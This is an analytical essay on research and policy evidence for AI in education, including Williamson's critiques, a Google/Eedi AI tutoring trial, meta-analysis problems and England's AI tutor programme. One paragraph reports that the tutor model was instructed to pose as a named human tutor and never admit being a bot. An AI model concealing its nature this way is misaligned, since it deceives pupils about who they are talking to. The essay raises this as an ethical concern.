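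Williamson also counts genetics as sensing, which stretches the concept too far. A laboratory needs to read a child's DNA only once because the result doesn't change. Comparing that result with statistics from three million other people looks much more like the older kind of power that Isin and Ruppert contrast with the new one. Brain imaging is therefore his only case for the claim about continuous sensing, and he gives no results on whether the readings were accurate or whether anybody learned more.

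### Do methods make their objects?

Williamson also takes his most ambitious claim about method from Ruppert. She argues that methods of producing data are performative, meaning they "bring into being the very objects they are meant to describe". Williamson applies this idea to brainwaves, bodies and polygenic scores, which he calls "methodological accomplishments" of experts, instruments and assumptions.

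A cautious reader could take the claim that methods make their objects to mean that methods select and shape what researchers see. Genetics supplies plenty of evidence for this weak reading. Earlier studies counted British participants with certain vocational qualifications and no degree as having 19 years of schooling. Okbay and colleagues decided that this was too high, and instead took the age at which each person left full-time education and subtracted five. Small decisions like this one affect the weights used to calculate genetic scores, and so everybody's score.

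Measuring education in years of schooling is a choice. *Beyond years of schooling* (Kvalvik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined separate milestones in Norway and found that DNA was most informative about which high school graduates went on to a bachelor's degree, and less informative about who then went on to a postgraduate degree. A count of years combines these steps, and a study of any one of them would have produced a different score.

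The strong reading of the claim is that the method creates the object. The samples that Okbay and colleagues held out of their association study are a good test of this. If the study had created the link between DNA and schooling, the link should have disappeared in those samples, but it didn't. Most participants over 50 had also finished their education decades before anyone could calculate such a score, so the score can't have influenced how long they stayed in school.

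A defender of the strong reading might reply that the method creates the idea of a "genetic propensity" for education that each child carries, even if it doesn't create the correlation. This reply has some merit, because the score combines the child's DNA with the parents' circumstances and the tendency of similar people to have children together, and nothing in a child's body corresponds to that mixture. The score also depends on the schools that people went to. Cheesman, Borgen and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic lottery goes to school*, point out that different variants might be associated with low attainment in a different social and educational setting.

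But a constructed measure can still be right or wrong about the world. Statisticians construct a country's inflation rate, for example, and can get it wrong. Researchers discovered what the polygenic score mixes together by checking it against families, which makes sense only if there was already something for the first method to misdescribe. The weak reading explains this, so the strong one isn't needed.

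The strong reading could still come true if schools began to act on the scores. If a school put high scorers in faster classes with its best teachers, those pupils would probably do better, and the score would seem to have predicted it. A researcher could detect this by checking whether the scores predicted pupils' results better in schools that used them than in similar schools that didn't.

Cheesman and colleagues found weak evidence that schools can affect the link. In an average Norwegian school, pupils whose genetic scores were one standard deviation higher did about 0.23 standard deviations better in reading, after controls for their parents' scores. In schools one standard deviation more effective at teaching reading, the advantage was about 0.22. The difference is tiny, didn't appear in numeracy, and was no longer statistically significant under the fullest set of controls. It is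 also in the opposite direction from the imagined school, because the score mattered slightly less where teaching was better.

The strong reading fits brain sensing better than it fits genetics. Geneticists can compare a score with a person's years of education, which are recorded whether or not anyone analyses their DNA. A headband's measurement of attention has no such independent check unless somebody compares it with what teachers observe or what pupils later remember. If a platform chose every task using that measurement, and pupils learned how to keep it high, "paying attention" in that classroom would come to mean, in part, producing the right pattern of voltages.

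## Company-run trials of AI tutors and the dispute over evidence

Since ChatGPT came out, companies have started testing generative AI tutors in schools, using chat messages and quiz answers as data. In a mid-2026 blog post, which the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) republished as *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Williamson mentions Google's trials of Gemini-based tutors in Sierra Leone and the UK. He also mentions a "measurement suite" that OpenAI built to assess learning with ChatGPT's Study Mode. One British trial, by Google and the maths platform Eedi, is a good test of his argument because the companies published its design and results in detail.

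### The LearnLM trial

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025) reported a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to conditions by chance. The seven-week trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini model that the company had trained further for teaching.

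The pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matched a common misconception. When pupils in the control group (91 pupils) got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a ready-made hint. Those in the tutoring group (74 pupils) entered an online chat instead. For each chat, the software chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of chat, and the pupil's screen looked the same in each. After the hint or chat, the pupil tried the question again.

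The results, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance, were:

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later answer in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils who chatted with either kind of tutor were clearly more likely to fix their original mistake than pupils who read a hint. The next unit is a better test of learning, because a pupil who has just talked a question through should get it right. On that test, LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4), or about 18 extra right answers in 328 sessions. The LearnLM team put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The abstract gives the 5.5 points without the interval.

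This comparison also includes only pupils who began the next unit on the same day. Pupils did so after 75% of sessions with human tutors and 70% of those with LearnLM. If LearnLM discouraged more of the weaker pupils from continuing, its results on the next unit would look better than they should. This is speculative, but the tutors' edits give some reason to suspect it. Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. The most common reason, given for 44% of the changes, was pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on.

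A later review of all 3,617 of LearnLM's drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But a qualified teacher checked every message, so the trial measured a teacher working with an AI. It didn't test how pupils would do with LearnLM alone, the arrangement that would save the most money. The LearnLM team also acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effects of months of AI tutoring, and that maths, with its definite answers, suits the method better than history or literature would.

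Google and Eedi controlled nearly every stage of the trial. Google supplied the model, Eedi supplied the platform and tutors, and Kevin McKee of Google and Bibi Groot of Eedi led the research and the writing. A committee at Google DeepMind carried out the ethics review, which the team call independent. Eedi's funders include the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, so the learning engineers Williamson writes about also have a small part in the trial.

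The instructions to LearnLM also raise an ethical question. It was instructed to pose as a named tutor and never admit to being a bot, and was given a sample reply for reminding rude pupils that they were "speaking to a real person". That claim was roughly true, because a real person approved each message and researchers had told pupils that tutors might use AI, but it would be false if the company removed the supervisors.

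The companies published enough detail for outsiders to find these weaknesses, but outsiders could not choose a different outcome to measure, such as a school exam three months later. In 2020, Williamson was concerned about this sort of control over research.

### The trouble with the academic evidence

Williamson's post is mainly about university research on artificial intelligence in education (AIED). He argues that so much of it is poor that policymakers can't rely on it, and that companies may therefore become "the main source of trusted evidence".

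Williamson begins with a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that made striking claims about how ChatGPT benefits students. Its publisher, Springer Nature, later retracted it over concerns about its integrity, but by then it had hundreds of citations.

Alyssa Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind that review and one other, and found that most did not ensure that students with and without ChatGPT received otherwise comparable teaching. For example, if one class gets ChatGPT's comments on every draft of an essay and another gets no comments, the first class may write better essays because of the feedback, which a teacher could have given. Lawson and colleagues concluded that the literature doesn't support claims that ChatGPT causes better learning.

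The LearnLM trial does well by this standard, because its human and AI sessions started from the same kind of mistake and used the same chat window and tutors. A company with a large number of pupils on its platform can run a better-controlled comparison than many academics can, which makes Williamson's worry more serious.

František Bartoš and colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning, most of which had reported significant benefits. According to Williamson, they found widespread publication bias in the results, meaning that positive findings are published more easily than null ones.

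Publishing only significantly positive results can greatly exaggerate an AI tutor's effect. Suppose a tutor really raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each test it with 25 pupils who use it and 25 who don't. Results from samples this small vary widely, so if only the significantly positive ones are published, the average published effect will be about 0.67 standard deviations, nearly seven times too large. Pooling those studies makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

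Bartoš and colleagues also found extreme differences between studies, so a single average may combine tools and tests that have little in common. They think AI may well help people learn, but they don't think the evidence yet justifies recommendations to schools. Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of these meta-analyses and found that none had a valid basis for its claims.

Stephen Downes, replying in June 2026, accepted that much of this research may be junk but denied that this was new. He said people had made the same complaint about education research more than 20 years earlier, and that the Campbell Collaboration, a network set up to produce better reviews, hadn't solved the problem. If he is right, poor academic research can't by itself explain why companies would become the trusted source now, and their money, platforms and access to pupils are likelier reasons.

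The shortage of good studies is real, though. Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review, found little rigorous evidence to guide schools. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), the Stanford researchers reviewed more than 800 papers and found strong causal evidence in 20. Many of the rest probably never tried to measure an effect, so the lack of such evidence doesn't make them bad studies.

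Organisations other than companies could also fill the gap. Accelerate, an American education organisation, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools during the 2025–26 school year and has promised to publish all the results, including disappointing ones. In England the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, plans three RCTs for 2027. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning, which asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers, as a homework aid in up to 51 schools. After six weeks, pupils will take a maths assessment in class.

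Google announced on 3 November 2026 that it was adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom everywhere (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Pupils around the world will have had the tool for months by the time the EEF has results.

### Faster tests

The main argument for another kind of evidence is speed. The model in the LearnLM trial was already out of date when the report appeared, and the team advised anyone repeating the study to use a newer Gemini model. *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends "implementation R&D", in which researchers repeatedly test and adjust a tool while schools use it. AI tools often record how teachers use them, so researchers need fewer slow classroom observations. Researchers can also run A/B tests, which compare results from users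 given different versions of one feature.

The LearnLM trial suggests an obvious experiment. A platform could let half its pupils leave the chat as soon as they had the right answer, ask the other half one more question, and compare how the two groups did on the next unit. The result would be useful, and a seven-week trial is a clumsy way to get it. But the result would help Google improve its tutor without helping a headteacher decide whether to buy one or hire a teaching assistant.

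Williamson objects that such tests are becoming the accepted proof of impact. Downes (2026) quotes him as saying that vendors' own prototype tests and measurements are "challenging or replacing" independent evaluation. Williamson would prefer something like the Multiple EdTech Impact Index, which has 15 indicators covering efficacy, effectiveness, ethics, equity and the environment. Downes understands the concern but considers neither approach authoritative.

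Who runs the tests matters more here than how quickly they are done. Implementation R&D doesn't have to be run by the vendor, since ASSISTments already lets outside researchers run quick randomised experiments on its platform. Using many indicators doesn't guarantee independence if the vendor supplies the data.

### England's tutoring programme

The government in England is trying to build testing into its policy on AI in education. In January 2026 the Department for Education (DfE) said it would trial AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year within two years. Experts responded that the evidence was "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The DfE (2026) also announced £23 million to expand its EdTech Testbeds, through which more than 1,000 schools and colleges will try out AI tools and assistive technology.

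The government's call for bids, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, covered English, maths, science and languages for pupils aged 13 to 15. The government promised robust testing in schools that year and aimed to make successful tools available nationally from 2027.

Sources differ on how many companies won contracts. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) gives six, but the government's *AI Classroom Tutors* page gives eight. Kenney (2026) names all eight in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. Eight is therefore the better figure. The figure of six may count partners together, since Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, which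 summarizes a post by Williamson, also gives six and lists Google and Eedi as a pair.

A few weeks later PA Consulting replaced Google, whose contract had been worth £360,000. The government said it wouldn't offer one supplier better terms than the rest. Google didn't tell Kenney why it left, but a government that lets one of the world's largest technology companies leave over terms has some bargaining power.

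According to *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the tender notice from the science and technology department (DSIT), the government will own the quality standard developed under the contracts and share it with other companies. Each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. This partly answers Williamson's older worry about firms owning theories of learning, but the suppliers will still help write the standard that others use to judge their products.

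Williamson calls this way of making policy "experimental futuring". According to Downes's (2026) summary of Williamson's article, the government first builds a prototype, then pilots it in schools, and expects to scale it up nationwide. Williamson objects that this sequence treats the future of AI in schools as settled and gives the public no stage at which to debate whether it wants AI tutors. The idea has roots in his earlier study, *Testing governance*, of public "innovation labs" that treat social problems as matters for research and development. In another post that NEPC republished, he describes education technology trade shows as "futuring events" that make a digital future look inevitable.

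The timetable supports him, because ministers named a number of pupils and a national launch date before they had chosen any companies. Pupils who started Year 10 in September 2026 won't take their GCSEs, the main exams at 16, until 2028, so the national launch will come before any evidence about those results. The LearnLM trial is also a weak guide to how such tools would work for the pupils the programme is meant to help. The share of pupils eligible for free school meals in its five schools ranged from 12% to 26%, compared with a national average of 25.7% for secondary schools.

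His account is less convincing if it means that testing can't change the outcome. The tender doesn't commit the government to buying anything, and officials have allowed unfavourable findings to become public. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a government-funded pilot found companies' evidence about their products was often "fragmented" and most of their claims were "impossible to substantiate". An exercise designed only to sell education technology is unlikely to have produced that finding. It will be clearer whether testing can change the outcome if a tutor does poorly in its trial and ministers have to decide whether to drop it. A fair trial would also need to include human tutors, as Google and Eedi's did, because the same money could pay for them instead.

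### Can he object to experiments and ask for better ones?

In 2020 Williamson objected to the growing authority of experimental science over education, but when he criticises AIED researchers in 2026 for poor controls and inflated effects, he is applying the standards of experimental science. It is unclear whether he would have objected less to good experiments.

It is consistent for Williamson to judge a field by its own standards without accepting that they are the only ones. But he goes further when he writes that academic AIED "should have proven itself a trusted source of research", and regrets that it didn't. This is a loss only if careful measurement of AI's effects would have been worth trusting.

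Williamson's praise for the Multiple EdTech Impact Index suggests a position consistent with his criticisms in both 2020 and 2026. Efficacy is one of the index's five domains, so experiments would count, but so would equity and ethics. On this view, he objected in 2020 that experiments were crowding out other research, and he objects in 2026 that many experiments are bad and that companies with a stake in the results are running more of them.

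The strong claim that methods create their objects doesn't fit, because publication bias can exaggerate an effect only if the effect has a true size.

Leaton Gray (2026), who co-edited the special feature that included Williamson's 2020 article, argues in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* that England has spent 15 years learning to find out whether interventions work, and may have become very good at answering the wrong questions. Her argument would hold however much the trials improved, because better evidence about interventions doesn't by itself overcome disadvantage. For instance, an excellent trial might show that an AI tutor raises poorer pupils' maths scores, but their schools could still be unable to find enough maths teachers.

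In 2020, Williamson worried that social and cultural research was under threat. He now expects companies to push aside academic AIED research, which is closer to what he said about Pearson and its research centre in 2017.

The data have also changed, with Eedi recording every answer and its timing rather than relying on DNA or brain sensors. Its instructions to LearnLM could include a prediction of the pupil's quiz score. If the prediction was below 50%, LearnLM was to use "brief, simple language", and if it was 80% or above, LearnLM was to help with more advanced concepts. BrainCo had hoped to adjust teaching continuously using brainwaves, and Eedi could do something similar with quiz answers. A prediction that was too low might come true, because the pupil would get an easier conversation and perhaps learn less from it. The trial can't show whether this happened, because it compared LearnLM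 with human tutors and not with a version of LearnLM that lacked the predictions.

Williamson's 2020 article was about data on learners, but this trial also collected data on teachers. Eedi logged what LearnLM drafted, what the tutor did with the draft and what the pupil received. Tutors changed or replaced 926 drafts, and each change records a qualified teacher's judgement about what to say to a particular child. A company could use these records to train an AI tutor that needs less supervision.
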